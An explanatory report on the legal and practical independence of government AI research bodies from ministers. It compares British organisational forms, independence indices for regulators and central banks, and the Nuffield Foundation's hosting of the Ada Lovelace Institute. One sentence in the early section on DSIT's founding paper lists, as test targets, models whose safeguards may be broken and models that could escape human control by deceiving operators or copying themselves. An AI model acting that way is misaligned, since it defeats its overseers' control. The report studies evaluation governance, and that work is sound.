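# The independence of government AI research bodies: separate boards, legal status and ministerial control

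## What government AI research bodies are and how ministers control them

Government AI research bodies are public organisations that test advanced AI systems, study their risks and advise ministers on what they find. Britain set up an early one, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar organisations in ten other countries, including France and Japan. In many cases a minister can rename such a body, change its work or close it without passing a law, even though governments often present these bodies as independent. How easily a minister can do this depends a good deal on the body's legal form, who employs its staff and who appoints its leaders.

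### Why governments wanted their own

Testing a model mostly means setting it tasks that would reveal a dangerous ability. The British institute was first part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), says testers were to check whether a model would help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon, and whether it would harm society through bias or persuasion. They were also to check whether its safeguards would survive a determined attempt to break them, and whether it could escape human control by deceiving its operators or copying itself. DSIT also asked the institute to do basic research, including work on better tests, and to pass information between companies, governments and academics.

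DSIT objected that most testing of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, where nobody outside could verify the results. It also argued that governments could not make good rules for a technology they did not understand. Some tests also require classified knowledge. To judge whether a model's advice on a nerve agent would work, for example, a tester has to know what does work, and states keep that information secret. DSIT concluded that only governments can run evaluations that bear on national security.

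The argument from secrecy is a good one when the tests concern weapons or cyberattacks, but it hardly applies to bias or persuasion, which a university can study. It also does not show that the testers must be part of a ministry, since AWE, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, is a separate company that the Ministry of Defence owns.

### How a British department works

A minister, usually a secretary of state, heads each department and answers to Parliament for what it does. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, explains that this duty rests on convention and precedent, although the ministerial code has also set it out since 1997. The minister decides policy and chooses which business to leave to officials, and on what conditions. So a research unit inside a department can run its own affairs only if a minister delegates them, and the minister can take them back.

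Civil servants act in the minister's name. English courts have accepted since the Carltona case of 1943 that an official's decision is, in law, the minister's own. Contracts and property are also in the minister's name. A secretary of state is a "corporation sole", an office with a legal existence that passes from one holder to the next. A unit within the department lacks legal personality, so it cannot own property, employ staff, sign contracts or sue in its own name. If it needs computing time, someone else has to sign the contract.

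A second line of responsibility covers money. Each government organisation has an accounting officer, who must answer to Parliament for how it looks after its money and other resources, according to *Public Finance*, a written answer from a Treasury minister (Livermore, 2025). In a department, this is the permanent secretary, the most senior civil servant, as HM Treasury's December 2025 list shows for the Cabinet Office and DSIT, among others. An accounting officer who thinks a minister's spending plan is improper or poor value can insist on a written instruction before carrying it out. This is a real check on ministers' spending, but it does little for a researcher whose report a minister wants to delay.

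### The legal forms, from nearest to furthest

The Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, classifies bodies by how much freedom from ministerial control they need to do their work. Its 2016 scheme appears in *Classification Of Public Bodies*, which the government's current guidance page, *Public bodies*, still refers departments to. The scheme divides arm's-length bodies, which do government work with some freedom from ministers' daily control, into three classes: executive agencies, non-departmental public bodies and non-ministerial departments. It doesn't cover units inside departments or private charities.

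| Form | Legal personality | Employer of the staff | Who chooses the leaders | Usual money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directorate | None | The department (civil servants) | A minister or official | The department's budget |
| Executive agency | None | The department (civil servants) | The minister, with a civil service recruitment process for the chief executive | The department's budget |
| Non-departmental public body | Usually its own | The body (public servants) | Ministers normally appoint the chair and non-executive members | A regular grant from the department |
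| Statutory corporation | Its own, from an act of Parliament | The corporation | Whoever the act names, often a minister | Varies with the act |
| Government-funded charity or company | Its own, once incorporated | The charity or company | Trustees, members or owners, who may include a minister | Grants and other income |

A directorate is a unit of a department. The nearest entry in the Cabinet Office's scheme is the "office or taskforce", which a minister can create at will and without legislation. A minister or official appoints its head, it publishes no accounts of its own, and the Cabinet Office expects most such units to last less than three years. The AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate. It has legally been part of the Cabinet Office since the Prime Minister broke up DSIT in July 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

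An executive agency is legally part of its department, which sets its policy, although it has its own chief executive, annual report, targets and usually a well-known name, such as the Met Office or the DVLA, which licenses drivers. Compared with a directorate, it mostly gains permanence and a clearer management structure. The Cabinet Office's *Executive Agencies Guidance* sets out two models of governance and ties the choice between them to how much independence the agency requires. Few people worry that ministers alter the Met Office's forecasts, so a scientific body can evidently work without interference even if it has no legal personality of its own. It is harder to say whether it could do so if its findings regularly embarrassed the government.

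A non-departmental public body, such as the Environment Agency, sits outside its department and normally outside the Crown. It holds its own contracts and employs its own staff, who are public servants but not civil servants. Its sponsor department funds it and answers for it to Parliament. Most of the money comes as "grant in aid", a regular payment that the body can spend on activities it chooses within broad limits agreed with the department, whereas an ordinary grant pays for one defined piece of work. Ministers still have strong control because they normally appoint the chair and the other non-executive members and usually set the strategic framework.

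The label can mislead, though, because it covers different kinds of body. The Cabinet Office also applies it to advisory bodies such as the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, which are committees of outside experts with no legal personality and a secretariat of civil servants. It also mentions three non-departmental bodies that belong to the Crown and employ civil servants, and tells departments not to create more. The Institute for Government cites Defence Equipment and Support, which buys equipment for the armed forces, as an example of how little a label can matter. Its classification changed with no apparent major change in its finances, governance or work.

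"Company", "statutory corporation" and "royal charter body" describe how an organisation acquired its legal personality, while "arm's-length body" means that the government controls its general policy. An organisation can be both a statutory corporation and an arm's-length body, as many non-departmental public bodies are, so statutory corporations are not really a separate level in this ranking. The Cabinet Office likewise calls it a "general misconception" that government-owned companies are an alternative to arm's-length bodies. An act does give a body some security, because it fixes the body's functions in law and ministers will generally need Parliament's agreement to abolish it. A royal charter may appear to give even more security, but the government discourages charters for new public bodies because it says they deny Parliament control.

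A charity or company that depends on government funding can be further from ministers' control than any other type of body, but it can also be closely controlled. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which decides what counts as the public sector in the national accounts, looks at who controls the organisation's general policy. Signs of government control include a power to appoint the people in charge, a veto over their appointment, and funding that comes with rights over how they spend it. Charitable status does not affect this classification, and some public bodies are registered charities. Private charities can also host research institutes, and the Nuffield Foundation, for instance, has some that are legally part of it.

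Non-ministerial departments are hard to place in any ranking of public bodies by distance from ministers. They employ civil servants and usually get their money directly from Parliament, but no minister runs them. The Food Standards Agency and the energy regulator Ofgem are examples. A body can therefore employ civil servants and still be well removed from ministers. Governments rarely choose this form for new bodies, because Parliament worries that it would have no minister to hold to account.

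### When a function belongs at arm's length

A department that wants a new arm's-length body has to show that the function meets at least one of three tests, which appear in the Cabinet Office's *The Approvals Process for the Creation of New Arm’s-Length Bodies*:

- The function is technical and needs external expertise.
- It needs "absolute political impartiality", and the public must be able to see that it has it.
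- It needs independence from ministers "to establish facts and/or figures with integrity".

AI testing seems to meet the test of technical expertise easily, and arguably meets the one about facts. A model's capabilities are a matter of fact, and findings about them are of little use if people suspect that a minister has slanted them. But meeting a test only makes a proposal eligible. Government policy is to create new bodies only as a last resort, so the department must first consider doing the work itself, giving it to an existing body or leaving it to somebody outside government. It then needs a costed business case and the approval of Cabinet Office ministers and the Chief Secretary to the Treasury before it can announce a new body. Turley (2026) confirmed in *Arms Length Bodies*, a written answer for the Cabinet Office in March 2026, that this process had not changed since July 2024.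 Under a review that the government announced in April 2025, departments must also justify the separate existence of the bodies they already have.

A directorate needs none of this, so a government in a hurry will tend to put a new research team inside a department. Ministers then control the research by default, even if no one has argued that they should.

The Institute for Government's *When should public bodies exist* (2023) criticises the three tests, unchanged since 2010, as "poorly calibrated to the needs and complexity of the modern state". It points out that governments also create bodies to take decisions that must outlast the political cycle. None of the tests mentions this purpose, which matters for research programmes that run longer than most ministers stay in post. MPs on the Public Accounts Committee, however, think that governments have created new bodies too freely. They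 found that ministers had set up some without always considering whether a new organisation was the right answer, according to *Government should merge more small public bodies, report urges* (Markson, 2026).

The Cabinet Office guidance also repeats a principle from the Treasury's rules on public money: "Independence is achieved by specifying how the ALB [arm's-length body] is to operate." On this view, legal form alone guarantees little. A separate corporation whose chair was appointed by a minister may have less freedom than an agency with clear written rules about publication. The principle is sound but limited, because inside a department the minister can rewrite the rules. The same guidance also lets ministers choose a body's legal form, so they help decide how independent it will be even though its independence would constrain them.

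### Governing boards and advisory boards

A governing board can decide an organisation's strategy, budget or leadership, while an advisory board gives advice that the host organisation may ignore. A board's title is a poor guide to which kind it is. The Cabinet Office notes that some offices inside departments have non-executive chairs and members who provide "strategic direction, advice and leadership", which would describe either kind. A better test is whether the board can dismiss the chief executive, or refuse a budget, against the minister's wishes.

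Legal personality affects how much control a board has. The directors of a company have a legal duty to exercise independent judgement, and they control the company's money and staff, although an owner can vote them out. A directorate has no money or staff of its own for a board to control. A minister may promise to follow the board's decisions, and may do so for years, but the board cannot legally enforce the promise.

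A government body's advice is easier to protect from ministers than its control over its own money and staff. Expert committees sit within departments, which fund them and provide civil servants to support them, yet the Cabinet Office insists that their advice is politically and operationally independent. That is plausible, since the members are outsiders who mostly have careers elsewhere. A minister who dislikes their advice can remove them from the committee but cannot end those careers. Researchers in a directorate are in a weaker position because the department employs them.

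### Regulators, and independence from companies

A regulator has legal powers over other people. It can demand information, set conditions or impose penalties, and those affected can usually challenge it in court. A research body produces findings. DSIT said in 2023 that its institute was "not a regulator", would not declare any system safe and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. A minister who pressures a regulator may get a company a licence it should not have, but pressure on a research body affects what everyone else gets to know, so the body's freedom to choose its questions and publish the answers matters more.

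The institute also has no power to make companies hand over their models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri say it relies on the goodwill of the leading developers. A body can be independent of ministers but not of AI companies, or the reverse. DSIT wanted evaluations "independent of commercial pressures", but it planned to borrow staff from the companies and to depend on them for access to their systems. Removing ministerial control would not solve these problems and might make them worse, since a company may find it harder to refuse a government than a charity.

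AI companies may also influence a research body indirectly, through the minister it depends on, because a minister who wants their investment has a reason to dislike bad news about their products. In the United States, the body that tests new models belongs to the government, not to any developer. By November 2026, its staff were reporting to the White House and it had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

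## What independence consists of and how it is measured

A minister can influence a research body through its leadership, remit, funding, staffing, contracts, publications and access to information, and through decisions about whether it continues to exist. A body may be free in some of these respects and wholly dependent in others. Since the 1990s, political scientists have tried to measure the independence of central banks and regulators, and their results suggest that a statute alone is not a reliable guide to how independent a body is in practice.

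### The seven powers

Power over leaders covers appointment, reappointment and dismissal. A minister with all three powers can pick a head who shares the government's views, and may then have little need to interfere elsewhere. The law can weaken the minister's control by giving the head a long fixed term, allowing dismissal only for causes such as misconduct, or leaving the choice to a board that the minister does not appoint. A ban on second terms also helps, because a head who hopes for reappointment has a reason to please whoever decides on it. Interference usually looks to outsiders like an ordinary departure. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, found few clear dismissals among the heads of European regulators. More often the head resigned first or the government declined to renew the appointment. Portugal's government, for example, did not reappoint Abel Mateus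 as chairman of the competition authority after he had argued with ministers over measures against former state-owned utilities.

The remit is the set of subjects a body works on. A minister who controls it can forbid a subject, but it is easier to add urgent tasks until staff have no time for that subject. Legislation or a charity's founding deed can remove this power by fixing the body's purposes and leaving the research programme to its own board. Outward signs that a minister has changed the remit are a new name, a new list of priorities or a topic that disappears from the website. None of these proves interference, since an elected government is entitled to decide what public research is for. A minister who changes the questions or methods of a study already under way is more clearly interfering.

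Whoever sets the budget can cut it, delay it or attach conditions. An endowment removes this power almost completely, while fees or a multi-year settlement remove part of it. A cut to one body is suspicious when similar bodies keep their money, though ministers can nearly always give another reason. Heads of these bodies sometimes say what they think the motive is. Steen Gade left the Danish environment agency two years after a centre-right government took office, believing that it wanted to deprive environmental work of funds.

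Control of staff and contracts is less visible. A department that employs the researchers can freeze recruitment, cap their pay or move them to other work, and one that signs the contracts can take months to approve a purchase of computing time. To be free of this control, a research body needs its own legal personality and an exemption from government pay rules, which often bind separate public bodies too. Deliberate interference is hard to detect because it looks the same as ordinary bureaucracy, which is usually the cause of such restrictions and delays. Whatever the cause, they may harm AI research more than a budget cut would, because good researchers have other offers and don't wait long.

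A minister with power over publication can block a report, edit it, or delay it until it no longer matters. The remedy is a written rule that the body publishes without clearance, preferably on dates announced in advance. However, findings about weapons or cyberattacks have to be checked for dangerous detail, and a minister can use that check as a pretext for political vetting. Outsiders may notice long gaps, summaries without data, or silence. When a body stops publishing altogether, as the American testing centre had by November 2026, outsiders can tell that something has changed but not who decided it.

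A research body cannot publish findings about a model it cannot examine, so its independence depends partly on access to information. A minister may control security clearances, government records and the informal introductions that persuade a company to cooperate. A legal right to demand information would remove much of this power, as would agreements with companies in the body's own name, but the state will still control clearances. Two signs of poor access are tests that finish after a product's release and tests on a weaker version than the one on sale.

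A minister with power over a body's existence can close it, merge it with another or move it to a different department. Establishing the body by act of Parliament makes this harder, and making it a separate trust or company makes it harder still, provided that the minister does not control its members or supply all its money. Ministers tend to present a closure as a reorganisation and say that the work will continue elsewhere, so it seldom looks like punishment.

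These powers overlap, so a minister who has lost one can often get the same result with another. For example, a minister who controls a body's budget can close it by removing all its funding, even if its statute protects it from abolition.

### Formal and actual independence

Formal independence is the protection a body has in statutes, deeds or agreements. Actual independence is the degree to which it decides and publishes without interference in practice. Under Hanretty and Koop's definition, a regulator is politically independent only if it makes its daily decisions without threats or inducements from politicians and without considering what politicians would prefer. A regulator that guesses the minister's wishes and follows them has therefore lost some independence, even if the minister never contacts it.

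The law probably has some effect on how independent a body is in practice. Politicians may respect a body's independence because they believe independent bodies make better decisions, want someone else to take the blame, think interference improper, or fear the criticism it would bring. But a body can be more or less independent than the law suggests. Hanretty and Koop note that drafters in Commonwealth countries typically give ministers broad powers that nobody intends them to use regularly, so a British body may be freer than its statute suggests. In some other countries, politicians are used to ignoring legal provisions that get in their way.

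### How researchers score a statute

Gilardi (2002), in *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*, built an index that much later work on regulators uses. It has 21 questions about a regulator's legal position, each scored between 0 and 1. A head's term of more than eight years scores 1, a five-year term scores 0.6, and no fixed term scores 0. The score is 0.67 if the law permits dismissal of the head only for reasons unrelated to policy, and 0 if whoever appointed the head can dismiss them at will. Gilardi sorts the questions into five dimensions, averages the scores within each, and then averages the five results.

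| Dimension | Questions | Weight of the dimension | Weight of each question | Nearest of the seven powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status of the head | 6 | 0.20 | 0.033 | Leaders |
| Status of the board | 6 | 0.20 | 0.033 | Leaders |
| Relations with government and parliament | 4 | 0.20 | 0.05 | None directly |
| Finance and organisation | 4 | 0.20 | 0.05 | Money; staff and contracts |
| Regulatory competencies | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Remit, in part |

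Gilardi gave the dimensions equal weight because he considered any weighting arbitrary. That is reasonable, but weighting the dimensions equally weights the questions very unequally. The only question about competencies, whether the regulator shares its field with anyone else, counts six times as much as the question about the length of the head's term.

The index also leaves out much of what matters to a research body. Two-fifths of it concerns leaders, but none of its questions cover who can close the regulator, whether it may publish without permission, or what information it can obtain. Legal personality does not affect the score either. Gilardi scored 33 regulators in seven countries. The scores ranged from 0, where a ministry did the regulating itself, to 0.75 for the Belgian and Italian energy regulators. Britain's Medicines Control Agency got 0.70, although it was an executive agency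 and so legally part of the Department of Health. Ofgem, which no minister runs, got 0.64.

Hanretty and Koop, in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, object that indices like this one mix up independence with breadth of powers, since a regulator can have many powers and still be told how to use them. They also object that Gilardi treats a law's silence on a point as weak protection, and assumes without evidence that the possible answers to each question are evenly spaced. They estimated the weights from a survey covering 175 regulators worldwide instead of choosing them themselves.

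Their method comes from educational testing, where an examiner wants to know how much each question reveals about a pupil's ability. Here the regulators are the pupils, the legal provisions are the questions, and formal independence is the ability that nobody can observe directly. For each regulator and question the model assumes a hidden response:

x* = α + βθ + ε

In this equation θ is the regulator's formal independence, α reflects how common strong protection is on that question, and ε is random error. The recorded answer depends on which of several thresholds x* has passed. The model estimates these thresholds, so the answers need not be evenly spaced. The most important number is β, the question's "discrimination". The larger β is, the better the answer separates well-protected regulators from poorly protected ones, and when β is near zero the answer is almost no help in predicting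 the rest of the statute.

Hanretty and Koop dropped four questions that failed: who appoints the head, who appoints the board, what the regulator must report to parliament, and whether it has sole charge of its field. The result on appointments is surprising because every index they knew of asked about them. In their data, appointment by the government went with slightly stronger protection elsewhere in the law. They suggest that earlier researchers had ranked the answers in the wrong order, because appointment by a parliament is not necessarily less political than appointment by ministers, especially where the same party controls both.

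The surviving weights reflect which provisions tend to appear together. In the version that Hanretty and Koop used for their later study, the question of whether the head may hold another public office has a β of 1.52, compared with 0.13 for the source of the regulator's money and 0.16 for control of its budget. A ban on second jobs is evidently a good sign that the drafters cared about independence. But a minister looking for a way to apply pressure will have other criteria, so the weights do not show that the ban protects a body ten times as well as a secure income.

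### Whether the law predicts behaviour

Since actual independence is hard to observe, Hanretty and Koop inferred it from the careers of 321 chief executives at 87 regulators in 17 West European countries. They calculated how often a change of government led to a new chief executive within six months, and how quickly chief executives turned over in general. They put both figures on a common scale, averaged them and reversed the sign, so that a higher score means more independence. They then compared this score with the formal independence score, allowing for differences between countries.

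Formal independence had a modest effect on actual independence. An increase of one standard deviation in formal independence raised actual independence by about 0.2, on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.82. The strength of the rule of law in a country mattered most. An improvement of one standard deviation in the rule of law, about the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom, raised actual independence by roughly 0.5. For Greece's financial markets regulator to become as independent as Germany's, Greece would have had to become as law-abiding as Norway and give the regulator nearly the strongest statute in the sample.

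Even this result depends on the statistical adjustments, since the plain correlation between formal and actual independence was only 0.03. The number of "veto players", the parties or institutions that must agree to a change of policy, may partly explain why it was so low. Gilardi found weaker statutes in countries with many veto players, while Hanretty and Koop found more actual independence there. If statutes tend to be weakest where politics already protects regulators, a simple comparison will hide any effect they have. The adjusted figure would then be the better one, but it is rather fragile. When Hanretty and Koop counted departures within nine or twelve months of a change of government, the effect of the law fell just short of significance even on a lenient test.

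Turnover is an imperfect measure too, because a head may leave for a better job, and a long-serving head may be either fearless or obedient. Hanretty and Koop checked the long-serving heads and found little sign of obedience. *De facto independence after delegation* (Maggetti, 2007) tried to measure the relationship between regulators and politicians more directly, in 16 West European regulators. Its indicators included how often people moved between politics and the agency, how often politicians and the agency were in contact, how partisan the appointments were, and how much politicians influenced the agency's budget and decisions.

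Maggetti used fuzzy-set analysis, which tests for necessary and sufficient conditions in small samples and lets a case belong to a category to a degree. A regulator might be 0.8 "independent in practice", for example, rather than simply in or out. Formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. Sweden's competition authority was freer in practice than on paper, while its financial regulator was less free in practice. Regulators seemed to be freer if they were older, or if they had strong statutes in countries with several veto players, although Hanretty and Koop found no effect of age in their larger sample.

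*The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) fits a line through the scores of 16 regulators. Each extra point of formal independence was associated with an extra 0.37 of a point of actual independence, with a standard error of 0.43, and formal independence accounted for 5% of the variation. With so few cases, the true slope could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.5 and 1.3, so the data fit a law with no effect about as well as one with a large effect. Such figures therefore don't prove that statutes don't matter, though people sometimes cite them as proof.

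The evidence on central banks covers more countries and a longer period. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti scored the laws of up to 72 countries between 1950 and 1989 on 16 legal variables in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992). Limits on lending to the government received half the total weight, and the governor's appointment, term and dismissal received a fifth. They chose these weights because they found them plausible, though equal weights gave similar results. They also counted how often each bank's governor changed, which ranged from once in 29 years in Iceland to almost once a year in Argentina.

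The rank correlation between the legal score and the turnover of central bank governors was practically zero in both industrial and developing countries. Argentine law gave the governor four years, but by tradition the governor offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed, so the average governor lasted about a year. The median legal scores of rich and poor countries were almost identical, at 0.33 and 0.34. Stronger laws went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where rapid turnover of governors went with higher inflation. Cukierman and colleagues also found that high inflation led to more turnover later, so turnover was partly a result of the inflation it seems to explain.

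All this suggests that a statute works best where people already expect governments to obey the law. Britain is such a country, so a statute may help protect a research body there. But politicians can work around new legal barriers. Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *(In)dependent Central Banks*, studied 316 appointments of central bank governors in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020. They judged how political each appointment was from the governor's biography, press coverage and a survey of 289 academic economists. Laws to shield governors from politics had not, on average, made appointments less political. Where a bank also gained more control over policy or its own finances, such laws were associated with more political appointments. Ioannidou and colleagues describe a seesaw effect, in which politicians who lose one means of control rely more on another. External pressure,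 such as the process of joining the European Union, limited this effect. Rangoni and Thatcher (2022), in *National de-delegation in multi-level settings*, likewise describe European politicians politicising regulators after giving them significant powers.

The seesaw means that protecting six of the seven powers may simply increase the pressure on the seventh. Hanretty and Koop found that who appoints the head is a poor guide to the rest of a statute, but the seesaw suggests that this finding applies only to the text of laws, since the choice of appointee seems to matter a good deal.

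It is less clear that independence improves a body's work. *Political independence, accountability, and the quality of regulatory decision-making* (Hanretty and Koop, 2017) found that formally independent competition authorities in 30 rich countries did better work. *Delegating political powers to regulatory agencies does not guarantee better policy enforcement* (LSE, 2015) reports that the independence of competition authorities had no significant effect on foreign investment or inflation. Both findings could be right, since many other things affect investment and inflation.

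### From regulators to research bodies

These figures do not apply directly to AI research bodies. Hanretty and Koop studied only organisations outside politicians' line of command, which by definition excludes a directorate. Companies can also challenge a regulator's decisions in court, but often no one harmed by a delayed research report knows about the delay.

Governments have a particular reason to make economic regulators independent. Investors will not build power stations if they expect the next minister to change the prices, so a government that wants their money benefits from giving up control over prices. Gilardi found much higher formal independence among economic regulators than among food and medicines regulators, which fits this explanation. A government gets a comparable benefit from an AI research body's independence only if outsiders rely on the body's findings, for instance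 when foreign governments use its tests. Otherwise, the minister risks embarrassment from unfavourable findings and gets little in return.

Independence would also be harder to measure. Outsiders can judge central banks by inflation figures, but nobody publishes a count of the findings an AI body has withheld. AI bodies are only a few years old, so they have had few heads and few changes of government, and a head who leaves may simply have accepted an AI company's salary. The general finding that legal and actual independence can differ probably applies to AI bodies too, but the size of the difference is unknown.

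### What an average hides

Consider an invented research institute. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scores 0.9 on each of six powers: its head has a long fixed term, its income is secure, it employs its own staff, it chooses its own subjects, it publishes without clearance and it has good access to information. On existence it scores 0, because the minister can close it at will. Its average is

(6 × 0.9 + 0) / 7 = 0.77

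This score looks excellent and is slightly above the highest in Gilardi's sample, though the two scales measure different things. But the minister can quickly end all six protections, and the head's fixed term offers little protection if the body is abolished.

An average lets a high score in one area make up for a low score in another, which is misleading when a minister needs only one effective power. Taking the lowest score or multiplying the scores together would give the invented institute 0, the same as a directorate that scores 0 on everything, although the institute's staff can publish a report without asking anyone and the directorate's staff cannot. It is better to report the seven scores separately and ask which combinations would let a minister get a particular result.

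A serious objection to worrying about whether a minister can close an institute is that closure is slow to organise, public and embarrassing, and ends the institute's useful work along with the work the minister dislikes. A minister cannot use it to soften one paragraph of a report. If no minister has ever closed such a body over its findings, the power may matter as little as the reserve powers in Commonwealth statutes, and the institute may be about as independent as its score of 0.77 indicates.

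But staff may change their behaviour in anticipation of interference. Suppose researchers at the invented institute think that each embarrassing report carries a 2% risk of closure. An outsider would probably see no closure for years. But ten such reports would carry a combined risk of about 18%, and researchers who need their salaries might reasonably decide to write fewer of them or phrase them more gently. The minister would then have influenced the research without doing anything, so a record free of interference would be as consistent with obedience as with freedom. Turnover figures would not show which it was, because a head who avoids trouble keeps the job.

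Researchers who could easily find work elsewhere, as many in AI could, have less to fear from an institute's closure. Managers who have spent years building the institute have more to lose, and they usually decide what it studies. The most useful evidence of independence is therefore what happened after the body published something its minister had a clear reason to dislike, and whether it published anything similar again.

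## The Nuffield Foundation's arrangement: a separate board without separate legal existence

The Nuffield Foundation is a private charity that funds research on education, welfare and justice in Britain. It also houses three research centres that have their own boards. One of them, the Ada Lovelace Institute, studies how AI and data affect society. Like a directorate in a ministry, the institute has no legal personality of its own, yet it openly criticises government policy and seems to come to no harm. A government that wants to copy the arrangement needs to know whether the institute is protected by its board or by having a private charity, rather than a ministry, as its host.

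### A charity with its own money

Lord Nuffield created the Foundation in June 1943 by a trust deed, which transferred property to trustees and set the purposes for which they may use it. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *2025 Annual report and financial statements* (2026), these purposes include advancing health, education and social well-being, and the trustees can add any other charitable purpose if they all declare it in writing. They could therefore take up AI without asking anyone outside the charity.

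There were eight trustees in May 2026, and they "act jointly as a corporate body". Together they are a single legal person, which owns the property, employs the staff and signs the contracts. This legal person continues when individual trustees leave, just as the office of secretary of state continues when ministers change. Ministers have no part in choosing the trustees, because existing trustees appoint new ones, according to the Nuffield Foundation's website. A trustee serves for five years, with up to four more by agreement. Keith Burnett, the chair, became a trustee in October 2017, according to the Charity Commission's *Trustees THE NUFFIELD FOUNDATION*, and Britain had five prime ministers between then and the beginning of 2026.

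The trustees keep overall responsibility for everything the Foundation does and take all its strategic and policy decisions together. Committees advise them under terms of reference that the Foundation sets.

Most of the money comes from an endowment, a pool of investments whose returns fund a charity's work. The Foundation's endowment was worth £535 million at the end of 2025 and paid for most of that year's £30.8 million of charitable spending. The trustees base their spending on the endowment's past value, adjusted for inflation, so a fall in share prices need not lead to immediate cuts. They could also sell investments in an emergency, because the law lets them spend all but about £22 million of the capital.

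The Foundation does take some government money. The Department for Education funds the Nuffield Early Language Intervention, a programme for young children who need help with spoken language. The department provided £3.1 million in 2025 and has promised to continue funding the programme until summer 2029. The Foundation set up a subsidiary company in 2021 to manage this grant. Unlike the Ada Lovelace Institute, the company is a separate legal entity, but the Foundation owns all of it, so this status gives it no obvious protection from the trustees.

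### Three centres in one charity

The Foundation calls its centres "semi-autonomous bodies". They are legally part of the Foundation but have their own governing structures, each with its own terms of reference (a written statement of what a board is for and what it may decide).

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, established in 1991, studies ethical questions in biology and medicine. The Foundation shares the Council's core costs equally with the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, and the Medical Research Council, a public funding body. The Council debates the issues and develops the strategy. A separate Governing Board, which includes the Foundation's chief executive, reviews and challenges that work, according to the Council's *Governance*. Because the three funders contribute equally, none can withdraw more than a third of the core budget. The other two centres lack this protection.

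People outside the Foundation evidently treat the Council as independent, even though it is not a separate legal body and cannot sign its own contracts. The Nuffield Foundation's *Annual report and financial statements 2022* (2023) records that the Health Secretary appointed the Council to review why disputes arise between doctors and parents over the care of critically ill children. The Council's legal status apparently did not deter the minister, who wanted an impartial answer to a painful question.

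The Nuffield Family Justice Observatory has worked since 2019 to improve the evidence that family courts in England and Wales use. It has about eight staff, and the Nuffield Foundation funded its entire £1.4 million budget in 2025. The Foundation's director of justice sits on the Observatory's board.

The Ada Lovelace Institute began in 2018. The Nuffield Foundation announced it as "an independent voice" and planned it with partners including the Royal Society, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK, a trade association for technology companies. The partners contributed expertise and some prestige, and the Foundation committed £5 million over five years. The latest list of the institute's board includes none of the Foundation's trustees or senior managers, so its board is more separate from the Foundation than those of the other two centres.

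None of the three boards has "formal fiduciary duties". A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put someone else's interests before one's own, and in a charity it falls on the trustees. The boards' members don't have this duty, so they don't face the legal risks that trustees do. But if the trustees overrule them, they can only complain or resign, because unlike company directors they have no legal duty to cite.

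### Who holds the seven powers over the Ada Lovelace Institute

The Foundation chooses the institute's leaders. In 2018 it appointed Alan Wilson, the departing head of the Alan Turing Institute, as the first chair (Nuffield Foundation, *Sir Alan Wilson appointed Executive Chair of the Ada Lovelace Institute*). It has since appointed two more chairs and both permanent directors, the second of whom, Gaia Marcus, was chosen through open recruitment (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2024). The institute has some say over its board, because its chair oversees the recruitment of new members jointly with the institute's executive and the Foundation, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Chair candidate information pack* (2023). But the chair must also monitor the director's performance with the Foundation's chief executive, and the pack mentions no power for the board to appoint or dismiss a director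 on its own.

It is harder to determine who controls the remit, because the board's role has changed. The table compares the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Appointment of Board Members* (2018), a brief for the first candidates, with the institute's later recruitment page, *Oversight Board*.

| | First board, 2018 | Later board |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy and remit | Sets them | Oversees them |
| Work plan | Contributes to it and approves it | Contributes to it and oversees it |
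| Finance | Manages risk and financial operations, and reviews future income | Reviews future income |
| Time expected of members | Two days a month | Up to six days a year |
| Annual payment | About £6,000 | £3,000 |

On paper, the board has clearly moved from deciding to advising. A good innocent explanation is that the institute had hardly any staff in 2018, so the board had to do work that a director and a team of about 26 people now do. The board's lost power may have gone to the director rather than the trustees. The accounts still give the board responsibility for "ongoing delivery, financial, and risk management", though only "within frameworks set by the Trustees". They also call it a Governing Board, while the recruitment page calls it an Oversight Board and its members "critical friends" of the executive. None of these documents suggests that the board could refuse a budget or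 remove a director against the Foundation's wishes, so it seems closer to an advisory board than its title in the accounts implies.

In practice the institute appears to have considerable freedom to choose its subjects. It published its own three-year strategy in 2025, and one of the four objectives is to examine ways of redistributing power and opportunity across society. It also runs a joint programme with the Foundation on AI in schools, which fits the Foundation's long interest in education but is also an obvious subject for an institute that studies AI's effects on people.

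The trustees control most of the money. The institute spent £2.9 million in 2025, down from £3.2 million the year before. Outside funders covered half of its spending in 2024 but only about a quarter in 2025, and new outside grants for specific work fell from £1.86 million to £0.32 million. Research grants tend to arrive unevenly, so one bad year may mean little, but if the fall continues, the institute will depend increasingly on its host. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Our funders* lists the Health Foundation and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, a public body, among the institute's past funders.

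The two kinds of money also differ in law. Outside grants are mostly "restricted", so the trustees must spend them on the purpose the donor named. The Foundation's own contribution sits in a "designated" fund, which the trustees have set aside for the institute but could lawfully use for something else. This fund held £1.26 million at the end of 2025. According to the accounts, the institute's funding covers the period to 2029, but at the 2025 rate of spending the fund would be empty within a year. The commitment therefore presumably depends on the trustees continuing to add money to the fund.

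The Foundation employs all of the institute's staff, sets their pay bands and holds the lease on the office they share. Any contract the institute makes is legally the Foundation's. The institute's director also belongs to the Foundation's Leadership Team, which handles planning, strategy and major decisions for the whole charity. This gives the institute a say in the Foundation's affairs and may make interference less likely, since the people who could interfere are colleagues who know the work. It also gives the director a reason to consider the Foundation's interests as well as the institute's.

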